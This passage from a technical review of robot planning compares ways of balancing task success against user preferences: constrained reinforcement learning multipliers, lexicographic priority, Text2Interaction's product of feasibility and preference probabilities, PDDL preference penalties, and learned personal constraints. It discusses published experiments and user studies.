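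Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*. Their robots imitate the style of a demonstration while keeping at least a fraction α of the best task score seen so far. Training starts with the task alone to find out what score is achievable. In a reaching task, a robot arm with α at 1.0 ignored the demonstrated style, which is the problem of exact ties again. At 0.9 it adopted some of the style, and at 0.8 all of it.

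They also tested a real four-legged robot, with α at 0.7. It used 14.5% less mechanical energy than a robot trained on the task alone to cover the same distances, and kept its feet in the air longer at each step, 0.37 seconds instead of 0.28. But the energy figures varied a lot between runs, and the hardware test didn't include a weighted sum. In simulation, a humanoid trained with half the total weight on style failed on stairs and stepping stones, while the constrained version managed both.

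Wen and colleagues chose α separately for different robots. Their task score is a weighted sum, which for the arm includes penalties for fast joint movement and abrupt actions, so keeping 90% of the score does not necessarily mean succeeding 90% as often.

### When a multiplier behaves like a weight

If the algorithm can find the right multiplier, a designer can sometimes use it as a fixed weight. In scene 1, with a required success rate of 0.70, plan C scores highest for any λ between about 1.05 and 1.20. These values are the reciprocals of the earlier range of weights.

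We can now replace C with the version at 0.50 and 0.50 and lower the required rate to 0.50. Plan A scores highest when λ is above 1.1, and plan B does when it is below. At exactly 1.1, A and B tie, and C still scores lower. The algorithm lowers λ when the robot uses A, because A exceeds the required rate, and raises it when the robot uses B. It therefore keeps switching between A and B and never settles on C.

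The same thing can happen when the best policy is random. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a central area. From the centre it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

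No fixed weights lead the robot to this solution. If one region has the highest weight, the robot stays there for good, and if the centre has the highest weight, the robot spends half its time there. If all three weights are equal, every policy scores the same, so the reward does not favour the right one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by feeding the multipliers to the policy and continuing to update them while the robot works. Each multiplier tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on one requirement, and when the shortfall is large enough, the robot switches regions. Over time, it meets every requirement on average. That suits a patrol, but in a handover the user cares about each occasion, so the method has the same drawback as the lottery between plans A and B.

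In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that the best multiplier can serve as a fixed weight. This generally fails, except when the threshold is so extreme that one objective dominates. Averages can hide the failure. When they trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit, progress looked steady averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. Their algorithm uses the previous update to correct the current one, which makes the final policy converge and not just the average policy.

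### A delivery robot that keeps off the grass

Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, compared a priority order with tuned weights. A simulated delivery robot had to reach front doors while avoiding steps it couldn't climb and, if possible, keeping off lawns. They chose 60 trips between 9 and 66 metres long. Each had a usable route on the pavement, but the straight line from start to finish crossed a lawn on 55 trips and met a step of at least 10 cm on 43.

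A pretrained policy, whose parameters Jia and How left unchanged, proposes 16 short paths at a time. Their method first bends each path away from the grass. If that would take the robot towards ground it can't cross, the method adds just enough correction to keep the risk from rising. It recalculates the size of this correction, a multiplier, at every adjustment. The method then keeps the paths with nearly the lowest risk. Among those, it keeps the ones that cross nearly the least grass, and then the ones that make the most progress towards the door.

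For comparison, they tried 12 weighted-sum settings on seven trips and ran the best three on the full set. The table shows averages over three repeats.

| Method | Successful trips (of 60) | Lawn per trip (m) | Trips with no lawn | Distance per trip (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| Filtering the original paths only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 27.4–27.7 |
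| Priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 36.9 |

The priority order did best on both success and preference, but added about 9 metres of driving per trip. Jia and How explain that a long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the robot away from steps on one trip may not do so on another. Filtering alone helped much less, because it could only choose among the paths the original policy proposed.

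The experiment ranked feasibility first, then preference, then progress. The robot took detours because protecting the lawn ranked above reaching the door quickly. Success improved mainly because the original policy so often got stuck at steps. In three of the 180 trips, the robot followed low-cost ground into a dead end and couldn't climb back onto the pavement, so keeping the next few metres feasible didn't always ensure that the delivery succeeded. The researchers also wrote the preference cost themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would want these priorities.

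The advantage mostly disappeared when Jia and How tested a robot arm on simulated household tasks. The arm succeeded 81% of the time with the priority order and 78% with a tuned weight, and it violated the preference about equally often under both. They had expected this because the costs varied less between tasks.

### Imitating strict priority with a large weight

An ordinary reward can have the same effect as strict priority if the preference reward has an upper limit. For example, if the preference reward always lies between 0 and 1 and success is worth more than 1, every successful run scores higher than every failed one. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) uses a similar method for robots that collect data. The robots lose a point for every time step, and the penalty for unfinished work is large enough that unsuccessful runs score below successful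 ones.

Ranking policies by their success rates requires a much larger weight. For an advantage of one percentage point to outweigh the whole range of the preference reward, the weight on success must exceed 100. For a tenth of a point, it must exceed 1,000. If success rates can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight reproduces the strict order exactly.

Large weights also make the preference harder to learn. If a policy's true success rate is 95% and we estimate it from 100 runs, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. With a weight of 100 on task success, this becomes 2.2 points of reward, more than twice the difference between fully satisfying the preference and ignoring it. Reducing the noise to a tenth of that difference would take about 47,500 runs.

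Jia and How saw a related problem when steering a trained arm that had to pass a rod through requested gaps between obstacles. They varied the weight on an obstacle-avoidance penalty from 0.001 to 1,000. With very small weights, the arm succeeded only 35% of the time. With weights of 10 or more, it succeeded 90% of the time but largely stopped following the requested route, because the penalty pushed it away from the gaps. It reached 100% success only with a weight near 1. Their own method also has a setting to choose, but it reached 100% success at every value from 0.1 to 1,000.

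## Maximising the chance that the plan works and pleases the user

A person who asks a robot to pass a screwdriver handle first wants to receive the screwdriver with the handle pointing towards them. Text2Interaction, Thumm and colleagues' system, looks for the plan most likely to complete the handover and satisfy that preference at once. The user gives one instruction in ordinary language, and nobody sets a weight, a slack or a minimum success rate.

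### The probability of a satisfied user

Thumm and colleagues count a user as satisfied only if the plan is feasible and also meets the user's preferences. The probability of this is:

P(satisfied) = P(feasible) × P(preferences met, given that the plan is feasible)

If the robot can carry out a handover 80% of the time, and 60% of those handovers are handle first, as the user prefers, it satisfies the user 48% of the time. This calculation doesn't require feasibility and preference to be independent, because the 60% covers only handovers where the plan works.

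The second factor splits into three factors, for preferences about the plan's steps, the control settings and the motion. Before the search for actions starts, a large language model (a program trained on text that can write prose and code) uses the instruction to choose the plan's steps, as a list of primitives, and the settings for the safety controller. Primitives are basic operations such as picking, pushing and handing over. The planner can't change these choices, so it treats the probability that they suit the user as an unknown constant. This constant multiplies every plan's score equally, so as long as it is above zero, it doesn't affect which plan ranks first.

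What remains is the action for each primitive, meaning the numbers that fix details such as where the gripper closes on the screwdriver. For a plan with H steps, the planner looks for the actions that maximise:

(Q₁ × F₁) × (Q₂ × F₂) × … × (Q_H × F_H)

Here Q₁ is the estimated probability that the first step is feasible, and F₁ is the value of the first step's preference function.

### Estimating whether each step will work

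The feasibility estimates use a method that Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues introduced in *STAP* (2022). The robot learns each primitive separately, with a reward of 1 if an attempt works and 0 if it fails. A Q-function is a learned function that predicts the reward an action will earn in a given state. Because rewards are 1 or 0, the average reward equals the share of attempts that work, so the Q-function estimates the probability of success.

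The way a robot carries out one step can make a later step fail. In an example from Agia and colleagues, a block lies out of reach and the robot has to pull it closer with an L-shaped hook. Some ways of picking up the hook work well but leave the robot unable to reach the block. A second learned model therefore predicts the state after each action, and the planner evaluates the next Q-function in that predicted state. If a grip makes the first step easy but the second nearly impossible, the product of the Q-values is low, whereas their sum could still be high.

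Q-functions can greatly overestimate an action's value in situations unlike their training data. *Text2Motion* (2023), the direct predecessor of Text2Interaction, gives the example of placing a dish on a table when the robot isn't holding one. Its planner compares several trained versions of each Q-function and rejects a plan if their predictions differ too much.

A feasible plan may still miss the goal, so *Text2Motion* first has the language model translate the instruction into conditions on the state of the scene. The planner then accepts only plans that it predicts will meet those conditions. In the objective above, an incomplete list of steps affects only the unknown constant, so the score doesn't show whether steps are missing.

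### Preferences written as code

The language model writes each preference function as a short piece of Python, using building blocks that Thumm and colleagues provide in the prompt. Some blocks return an object's position and orientation, and others measure a distance or an angle. The rest convert the measurement into a number between 0 and 1, which the planner treats as the probability that the user will be satisfied.

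Their example for "Place the object left of the blue box" works like this:

1. Look up where the blue box is now.
2. Predict where the object will be after the proposed action.
3. Measure how far to the left of the box that position is.
4. Return 0 if the distance is zero or less, 1 if it is at least 10 cm, and a proportional value in between.

A placement 4 cm to the left of the box therefore scores 0.4, one 15 cm to the left scores 1, and one to the right scores 0. The code measures only leftward distance, so an object 10 cm to the left but far behind the box also scores 1.

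The user never mentioned 10 cm, but that number in the generated function can determine how much success the robot gives up. Suppose a placement 5 cm to the left would succeed 90% of the time, while one 10 cm to the left is close to a shelf and would succeed 60% of the time. With the function above, the products are 0.45 and 0.60, so the planner chooses the riskier placement. If the function had returned 1 from 5 cm onwards, the products would be 0.90 and 0.60, and the planner would choose the safer one. The trade-off between success and preference remains, but it now depends on a distance in the code, which is at least easier for a user to understand and correct than an abstract weight.

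Some preferences can end up outside the product. Thumm and colleagues describe two ways the system can respond when a user asks the robot to put a vase on the desk carefully. It can write a preference function that favours a small angle between the base of the vase and the desk, or it can select a softer and slower controller. With the preference function, the planner weighs carefulness against feasibility. The controller, however, is chosen before the search begins, so the planner can't give up any carefulness to make the plan more likely to work.

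### Searching for the best actions

Actions are continuous, so the planner can't check them all. Instead it uses the cross-entropy method, which draws many random sets of actions, scores each by the product, and keeps the best fraction. It then draws the next round near those it kept, and repeats. Agia and colleagues found it useful to start near the trained policies' actions, because uniform sampling works poorly for long plans.

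To save time, Thumm and colleagues score each set of actions with a single predicted future instead of averaging over many. They considered this reasonable because the predictions of their learned models varied little. It would be less reasonable for an object that may roll away or fall over.

If even the best set of actions scores zero, the system treats the list of primitives as probably wrong and plans only the next step. The language model proposes several primitives and writes a preference function for each. The planner then picks the primitive and action with the highest product of Q, F and the likelihood the language model assigns to the primitive. From the predicted new state, the system tries to plan the rest of the sequence.

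The likelihood in this fallback comes from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the words describing the primitive. The planner multiplies it by Q and F as if it were the probability that the user wants that step, but it measures how likely the phrase is as text, which may be a rough guide to what the user wants.

### The product in the two scenes

In the two-scene table, no single weight made plan C score highest in both scenes. The product ranks C highest in both and has no parameters to tune. In scene 1, C scores 0.28, against 0.147 for B and 0.095 for A. In scene 2, C scores 0.48, against 0.45 for A and 0.095 for B. These scores are joint probabilities only if we read F as the chance that a plan meets the preference when it works.

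Thumm and colleagues describe a similar choice in the screwdriver task. The sequence most likely to succeed leaves the handle hard to grasp. Another scores well on preference but requires the robot to pick up the screwdriver by its tip, which will most likely fail. A third is both feasible and preferable, and it is chosen because it has the highest product of success probability and preference score.

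Maximising the product also selects the version of plan C with both probabilities at 0.50, which no weighted sum can select. That plan satisfies the user 25% of the time. The lottery between A and B has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights, but it satisfies the user only about 12% of the time because it rarely completes the task in the right manner.

### Whether the weight has gone

Taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged:

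log(Q × F) = log Q + log F

Maximising the product is therefore the same as maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two probabilities, with both weights equal to 1. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in F from 0.10 to 0.20 counts as much as a rise from 0.40 to 0.80, because both double F. A fall in Q from 0.70 to 0.15 counts much more than a fall from 0.90 to 0.80. This is why maximising the product can lead to the choices that looked inconsistent under a fixed rate of exchange.

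We can reintroduce a weight by raising F to a power k, which gives log Q + k log F. A larger k makes the preference matter more. The table shows the scores for three values of k, with each scene's highest score in bold.

| Scene | Plan | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.300 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 1 | B | 0.148 | 0.147 | **0.144** |
| 1 | C | **0.443** | **0.280** | 0.112 |
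| 2 | A | **0.636** | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| 2 | B | 0.097 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 2 | C | 0.620 | **0.480** | **0.288** |

Plan C ranks first in scene 1 if k is between about 0.22 and 1.72, and in scene 2 if k is between about 0.65 and 4.5. Any value from 0.65 to 1.7 therefore ranks it first in both, though other scenes could narrow or eliminate this range.

Some compromise plans still cannot be selected. If scene 1 offered only A, B and a plan with Q at 0.35 and F at 0.30, no value of k would select the new plan, even though neither A nor B beats it on both Q and F. This is less worrying than the gap in the weighted sum, since the new plan would satisfy the user only about 10% of the time.

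### The value of a success without the preference

A good reason to set k to 1 is that the product is then the probability that the user is satisfied, as Thumm and colleagues define satisfaction. But that definition contains a value judgement. Maximising this probability is the same as maximising an expected reward of 1 when the robot succeeds in the preferred manner and 0 otherwise, so delivering a screwdriver blade first gets a reward of 0, the same as dropping it.

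That may be right for someone whose grip is too weak to turn the screwdriver round. Most people would take it by the blade, turn it round and be mildly annoyed. Let s be the value of such a delivery, on a scale where a failure is worth 0 and a handle-first delivery is worth 1. The expected value of a plan is then:

Q × (s + (1 − s) × F)

When s is 0, this equals the product. When s is 1, only Q counts. Plan C has the highest value when s is below about 0.43 in scene 1 and below about 0.23 in scene 2. For a user who considers a blade-first delivery half as good as a handle-first one, plan A is better in both scenes, but maximising the product selects plan C.

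So s is an exchange rate between success and preference, and the product fixes it at zero. It is easier to think about than w because it refers to two outcomes a user can picture. Like w, it is hard to learn from comparisons between single runs, because users with different values of s between 0 and 1 may all rank the outcomes the same way.

### A zero as a veto

If a preference function returns 0, the whole product is 0, even when the plan is certain to work. This is useful when the preference is close to a requirement, such as never pointing the blade at the user, but when the preference is mild, the planner rejects a plan that the user would have accepted. The generated function for the blue box gives 0 both to an object placed exactly level with the box and to one on the far side of the table. If all the plans in a round of the search score 0, the scores don't show which came closest.

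A simple precaution is to keep scores away from the extremes. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a language model estimates how well each of several robot behaviours fits an instruction, and the prompt forbids scores of exactly 0 or 1. A minimum score would help the search in Text2Interaction, but it would barely weaken the veto. With a minimum of 0.01, a blade-first plan that is certain to work scores 0.01, while a handle-first plan that works 2% of the time, with F at 0.90, scores 0.018. The planner would therefore choose the handle-first plan, even though it fails 98% of the time.

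### Errors in the preference functions

Thumm and colleagues assume that the preference functions match the true probabilities of user satisfaction, but some errors are harmless. For example, if a function returns half the true probability for every plan, each product also halves and the ranking stays the same.

Errors in sharpness do matter. A function is too sharp if it exaggerates the differences between plans. If the language model's function returns the square of the true probability, 0.10 becomes 0.01, 0.40 becomes 0.16 and 0.98 becomes 0.96. This is the same as setting k to 2, and in scene 1 the planner picks plan B, which usually fails. A function that returns the square root is too flat, and in scene 2 the planner picks plan A. In both cases the shape of the function has the same effect as a weight, even though nobody has chosen one.

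The same thing can happen when a request has several parts. The system's AND block multiplies the probabilities of two conditions, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. If a user wants the handle "towards me and easy to grab", and these amount to the same condition with a probability of 0.40, the combined probability should be 0.40, but the block returns 0.16. The OR block returns 0.64, which is too high. Checking one preference at two steps can also count it twice. The formal derivation avoids this by conditioning each step on the success of the earlier ones, but the generated functions may not do this.

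Another assumption is that what happens after a step doesn't affect whether that step satisfies the user. Thumm and colleagues found this reasonable in their experiments but expect it to fail for more complex preferences. For example, a user might not mind where the robot puts a box down, unless it later blocks the drawer they need.

### What 18 people thought of it

In the trial by Thumm and colleagues, the 18 participants, nearly all of whom had worked with robots before, first chose their safety settings. A real robot arm then handed them the screwdriver using two methods. The baseline was *Text2Motion*, which maximised the chance of success and ignored preferences about motion. The other was Text2Interaction, with an instruction the researchers had written in advance to point the handle towards the user. Finally, participants gave their own instructions.

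Seventeen of the 18 participants (94%) preferred Text2Interaction with the prepared instruction to the baseline, and 15 (83%) agreed that the system integrated their preferences into the robot's plan. They also rated it as more intelligent, cooperative, trustworthy and comfortable than the baseline, and these differences were statistically significant. 83% found it easy to communicate what they wanted, and 67% preferred the result of their own instruction to that of the prepared one.

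The last figure is perhaps the most informative about personalisation, because both versions took motion preferences into account. A third of the participants did not prefer the robot that followed their own instructions. The prepared instruction may already have covered what most people want from a handover, or the system may have misinterpreted some of the personal ones.

The 94% is less informative about the product. The baseline had no information about the handle, so almost any method that used the instruction would have had an advantage. A planner that gave the same preference functions a sensible weight might have pleased people just as much. The study shows that users noticed and liked the change in behaviour, and that one instruction was enough to produce it.

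### The product against a sum in simulation

Thumm and colleagues made the comparison with a sum of rewards in simulation. They wrote 15 object-arrangement tasks, each with an instruction, a fixed list of steps and handwritten preference functions that served as the correct answer. In each of three trials per task, the language model had to write new preference functions from a prompt that included three randomly chosen examples from the other 14 tasks. They then ran each of the 45 trials 100 times from random starting positions.

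They compared four planners, which differed only in what they maximised:

| Planner | Score to maximise |
|---|---|
| Handwritten preferences | Product of Q and the handwritten F over all steps |
| Success only | Product of Q over all steps |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of Q + F over all steps |
| Text2Interaction | Product of Q and the generated F over all steps |

The language model produced working code in all 45 trials. Text2Interaction achieved significantly higher preference scores than the success-only planner and the sum of rewards, with a success rate about the same as theirs or higher. Thumm and colleagues' project page differs slightly, reporting high preference scores with "only minor reductions of success rate". We should expect some loss of success, because with perfect estimates and a perfect search, no planner could succeed more often than one that maximises success alone. Errors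 in the estimates and chance probably explain the cases where Text2Interaction matched or beat the success-only planner.

The sum of rewards differs from the product in two ways. It adds Q to F within each step, with equal weights, and it adds scores across steps, so one impossible step lowers a long plan's total only slightly. The second problem is unrelated to preferences, and a designer could fix it by multiplying Q across steps, multiplying F across steps, and adding the two products with a weight. The experiment didn't include such a planner or any tuned weight, so it shows that the product beats a naive sum, but not how much of that advantage would remain against a more careful one.

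The preference scores also come from functions that the researchers wrote. These scores measure how closely the generated functions match one reading of each instruction, which isn't always the one a user would intend.

### Requests that the system handles badly

Vague requests, such as placing an object "as far left of the table as possible", are hard to turn into a preference function. The function has to return a number between 0 and 1, so the language model must choose the distance at which the user would be fully satisfied, which the instruction doesn't specify. The instruction also leaves unclear how much risk is acceptable, and a placement at the very edge of the table fits the wording best but may be the most likely to fail.

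Requests that differ too much from the examples in the prompt are a more serious problem. With a screwdriver handover as the example in the prompt, Thumm and colleagues got reasonable functions for "Hand me an ice cream", but the system failed on a request to fold a piece of paper into a square. They report that language models tend to invent a function in such cases instead of returning an empty one. The planner then maximises a probability that has little to do with the user's preferences, and the score does not reveal the error. They suggest detecting unfamiliar requests or training the model on a large set of preferences. As another safeguard, the rules in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* require the language model to choose "an option not listed here" when no available behaviour fully meets the request.

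These results come from a version of GPT-4 released in early 2024, which took an average of 29 seconds to answer each query. Newer models would probably write better functions and handle a wider range of requests. They could also ask the user what "far left" means. But even with better functions, the method would still assume that a plan that succeeds without satisfying the preference is worth nothing, because that assumption is part of the objective.

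### Work since 2024

Recent work still uses the product of probabilities to assess whether a plan is feasible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats the reliable execution of long tasks as a problem of estimating and maximising the probability that a sequence of behaviours succeeds. Other recent systems also translate a user's words into something the robot can use, as Text2Interaction does, but their output is often not a probability.

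*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* returns to using weights. Participants described how they wanted a robot to move in different scenes, then judged the rules and weights that the system derived from their descriptions. The robot didn't apply those weights during the user study, so participants were approving the translation and its explanations. They hadn't seen how much efficiency the robot would lose by keeping its distance from people.

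*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system for people with paralysis, who find it tiring to answer long series of comparisons. The system uses a language model to turn their comments and clinical knowledge into a decision tree, a set of branching rules that a person can read and check. It then uses a language model again to check the rules for safety. In a study with ten people, this took significantly less physical and mental effort than the traditional approach. The rules don't by themselves estimate how likely the robot is to succeed.

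*TacStyle* (2026) addresses preferences that come in degrees, such as how gently a robot should touch something. The robot learns a structured map of its possible styles of behaviour, and a language model selects a point on that map based on the user's request. Users may need to label only a few styles, such as the gentlest and the most forceful, for the robot to produce those in between. Selecting a style directly avoids the need for a threshold like 10 cm. To weigh the style against the chance of success, a planner would still need a measure of how much the user minds a deviation from it.

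In *LLM-Handover* (2025), a robot handing over an object uses a language model to work out what the person will do with it next. In the study, 86% of participants preferred this system to an earlier one, GraspGPT. With a mug, however, the robot presented the handle correctly but held the mug upside down, because the rules for orienting objects didn't cover the mug's alignment. People had to adjust their grip in 14% of the mug handovers, compared with 7% for GraspGPT. A preference function that covers only the handle would allow the same mistake.

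*Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer et al., 2025) turns speech into explicit constraints. A model that processes both images and text identifies the object and the part that the person will need to hold, and the robot keeps its gripper off that part. In a study with 30 people, leaving that part free increased trust in the robot. Keeping the gripper away from the receiving hand increased perceived safety, and people were most comfortable when the robot did both. Because leaving the part free is a condition on the grasp, the robot doesn't have to estimate how likely each angle is to please the user.

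## Preferences as constraints on a plan

A planner can treat many preferences as conditions on the plan, as *Intent-Handover* does with the part of an object that a person needs to hold. If completing the task is also a condition, a plan can't make up for failing the task by pleasing the user. Narcomey and colleagues require every plan to reach the goal and penalize it for each preference it breaks. In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver and colleagues learn extra constraints for each person and look for a plan that meets both these and the engineers' constraints.

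### A goal that every plan must reach

Narcomey and colleagues describe the task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. The description lists the objects, the actions, and the facts that can be true or false of the objects, such as whether a cupboard is open. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal.

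A preference is a condition on how the plan unfolds, for instance that the snacks reach the table before the dishes. A plan must complete the task to be valid, and breaking a preference only adds a penalty. If a user has three preferences with a penalty of 1 each, a plan that sets the table but breaks all three is valid, with a total penalty of 3. Leaving a bowl in the cupboard makes a plan invalid even if it satisfies every preference, so nobody has to decide how much preferences should count against completing the task.

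Treating preferences as constraints avoids the identification problem that affects weighted sums, because planning doesn't require knowing how much success a user would give up for a preference. Narcomey and colleagues' comparisons don't measure this, since both runs in each comparison reach the goal.

However, the plan is guaranteed to reach the goal only if each action has its stated effects. This kind of description assumes that it does, so it cannot represent a plan that works 70% of the time. If all three plans in scene 1 of the two-scene table reach the goal under this assumption, the planner will pick plan B, which satisfies the preference most often but fails 85% of the time. A designer could require plans to succeed at least 60% of the time, and the planner would then pick plan C in both scenes. But someone would have to choose that minimum, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

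### Inferring three preferences from ten comparisons

Narcomey and colleagues tested their method on a table-setting task in Habitat 2.0, a simulator of home interiors. They considered three kinds of preference: whether the cupboards and other receptacles end up open or closed, how many of them the robot operates, and the order in which it completes the parts of the task. Each user has one setting for each kind, which can be "no preference".

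Each simulated user answered ten comparisons. A neural network took the runs and the answers as input and predicted the user's settings through three outputs, one per preference. The full dataset contained about 2.6 million sets of answers, each labelled with the user's true preferences.

Ten answers often fit more than one set of preferences. Narcomey and colleagues therefore trained some of their networks on probabilities instead of a single correct value. For example, if four sets of preferences fit the ten answers, and the user wants the cupboards closed in three of them, the target for the cupboard output is a 75% chance of "closed".

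They compared the networks with a baseline that picks at random among the preferences consistent with every answer. They also varied how reliably the simulated users chose. At the noise level that Narcomey and colleagues call typical, a user comparing two runs whose costs differ by 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time. The table shows how often each method got all three preferences right, with both networks trained on probabilities.

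| Method | No noise | Slight noise | Typical noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noiseless answers | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Network trained on slightly noisy answers | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Consistency baseline | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The baseline does best when the answers are perfect, but a single wrong answer can rule out the user's true preferences. If each answer has a 73% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 4% of the time. The network tolerates mistakes better, but its accuracy still falls from 0.72 to 0.17.

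The score requires all three predictions to be right, so 0.17 would correspond to about 55% accuracy on each if they were equally hard and independent. Ambiguity doesn't explain the fall, because the score still fell from 0.82 to 0.18 when Narcomey and colleagues accepted any prediction consistent with the answers the user would have given without noise.

Training on slightly noisy answers helped a little, but more noise didn't help further. The comparisons came from a predefined set, so a system that chose its own questions might do better with the same number of comparisons. It could also stop asking when the predicted probabilities were clear enough, which Narcomey and colleagues suggest as future work.

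No real people took part, and the results measure how accurate the predictions were, not whether anyone liked the resulting plans. The planning framework protects the task when a prediction is wrong. If the robot misjudges all three preferences, its plan will still set the table, although it will annoy the user.

### The balance between preferences

The costs still matter when preferences conflict. Narcomey and colleagues give the example of a kitchen where all the cupboards start open, and a user who wants them closed but also wants the robot to operate them as little as possible. The robot can't do both, and the costs determine which preference it should satisfy. They made all the preferences equally important by fixing the costs rather than learning them.

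With equal costs, closing the cupboards and leaving them alone are equally good plans, so the planner's choice is arbitrary. Equal costs can also produce a clear but wrong choice. A user may care a lot about closed cupboards and only slightly about the other two preferences, but a plan that leaves the cupboards open costs 1 and a plan that breaks both minor preferences costs 2, so the planner leaves the cupboards open.

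So the planner still needs weights, but only to trade preferences off against each other, not against task success. These weights are less dangerous, because a bad one can't make the planner abandon the goal. They should also be easier to learn, since comparisons between successful runs do provide information about them. But a network that predicts only which preferences a user has, not how strongly the user holds them, can't supply these weights.

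### Narrowing the choices for one person

Silver and colleagues start from a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and constraints that are true or false for any choice of values. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints are true.

In the main example, a robot arm feeds someone who can't easily feed themselves. When the person asks for a bite, the robot generates a problem whose variables include the position of the plate, the position of the drink, the arm's joint angles above the plate, the dipping sauce, and the signal that the person is ready. Engineers supply the fixed constraints. For instance, the plate and the drink can't overlap, and the arm must be able to reach the chosen pose. To solve the problem, the robot starts with a candidate solution and randomly changes a few values at a time until every constraint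 holds.

Such a problem usually has many solutions, and a robot without personalisation would take any of them. Silver and colleagues' robot adds constraints learned for the individual user, which narrow the choice to those the user should also like.

This resembles strict priority, but true-or-false constraints avoid its problem with exact ties because every solution that meets the fixed constraints counts as equally good at the task. The drawback is that the robot ignores differences in reliability among those solutions.

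### Learning when the arm is in the way

The robot's arm can block the user's view, and people differ in how much they mind. For any arm pose, the robot calculates a score for how much of the view the arm blocks. Each user's constraint is that this score must not exceed a threshold, which the robot learns by occasionally asking the user whether the view is blocked.

Suppose a user accepts a pose with a score of 0.2 and complains about one with a score of 0.6. The threshold must lie between them, and the robot can treat every value in that range as equally likely. A pose with a score of 0.4 then has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and one with a score of 0.25 has an 87.5% chance.

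The constraint applies to any variable that represents an arm pose, so a robot that learns the threshold while feeding someone can also use it when bringing them a drink. The robot can also find new poses when the table changes, which it couldn't do if it had only memorised the plate positions the user liked.

### Tastes written as text

For choices such as sauces and books, the robot learns a short text summary of the user's likes and dislikes, which a language model writes from the user's feedback so far. When the planner considers a sauce, it uses the language model to judge, from this summary and the food on the plate, whether the user would enjoy the sauce with that food.

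Silver and colleagues also needed a measure of the language model's confidence. Its word probabilities were a poor measure because they were usually very high even when the model was wrong. They instead asked the model for a rating from 0 to 10 and treated an 8 as an 80% chance that the user would like the item. They also asked for several possible explanations of the feedback in each summary, so that the robot wouldn't commit to one too early.

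### Exploring without breaking the fixed constraints

A robot that always chooses what it already predicts the user will like may never discover anything better. When Silver and colleagues let their robot explore, it stops enforcing the personal constraints and looks for the solution whose outcome it can predict least confidently, while still meeting every fixed constraint.

The robot measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is highest when both answers are equally likely. In the example above, asking about the pose with a score of 0.4 has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with about 0.54 bits for the pose with a score of 0.25, so the robot tries the first. If the user always answered consistently and a suitable pose always existed, five such questions would narrow the range for the threshold from a width of 0.4 to about 0.01. With several personal constraints, the robot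 chooses the action that maximises their average entropy, so one action can test more than one of them.

Silver and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot that brings books to someone in bed. The user likes *1984*, so the robot infers that they may also like *Fahrenheit 451*, another dystopian novel. It brings *The Double Helix* instead, because the user's reaction is harder to predict. The user doesn't enjoy it, which suggests they wouldn't like *Cosmos* either.

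The robot learns this by giving the user an unwanted book. In the same environment, it also has to learn how far the user can reach, and the task itself fails if the handover is outside that range. Because the reach limit is a learned personal constraint, the robot may break it while exploring. Meeting the fixed constraints therefore protects the task only as far as the engineers could specify it before meeting the user.

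### Three simulations and five meals

Silver and colleagues tested the system in three simulated environments. In one, the robot cooked meals for a user who cared about the quantity and temperature of each ingredient. In another, it dusted shelves and tables for a user who wanted only two of the seven surfaces cleaned. The third was the book delivery. The researchers ran every method ten times in each environment with different random seeds.

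Of the four baselines, one never updated its personal constraints, one always enforced its current ones, one ignored them while exploring, and one switched at random between enforcing and ignoring them. The full system personalised better and faster than all four in every environment. With the books, the baseline that always enforced its constraints kept to the first book and handover position that worked, and never learned the rest of the user's tastes or reach.

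These results support exploring where uncertainty is greatest. They don't show that constraints work better than rewards, because all the baselines used the same fixed constraints and none learned a reward.

Next, 60 people in an online study considered five meals, such as chips with ketchup or barbecue sauce. The settings included eating alone, with a friend or in front of the television. For each meal, participants compared the system's choices with those of a version that never learned. They then chose the sauce, the ready signal and whether the robot should speak, and judged from images whether the arm would block their view. The system used these answers for the next meal.

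Participants significantly preferred the personalised choices at every meal after the first (p < 0.005), and the system predicted their answers more accurately as the study went on. Their tastes varied a lot, with 29 different sequences of sauce choices among the 60 people. The comparison was fairer than one with random choices, because the other version used a language model with general knowledge, for example that peanut butter would be an odd dip for chips. However, nobody was fed during the study, and only 13 participants had ever been fed as adults.

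One participant completed the first four meals online and then continued with a real robot. At the fifth meal, the robot moved the plate so its arm wouldn't block the participant's view. When someone added a drink, which hadn't featured in the earlier meals, the robot rearranged the plate and the drink so it could reach both without blocking the view. This shows that a learned constraint can carry over to a new object, although one demonstration isn't enough to tell how reliably it does.

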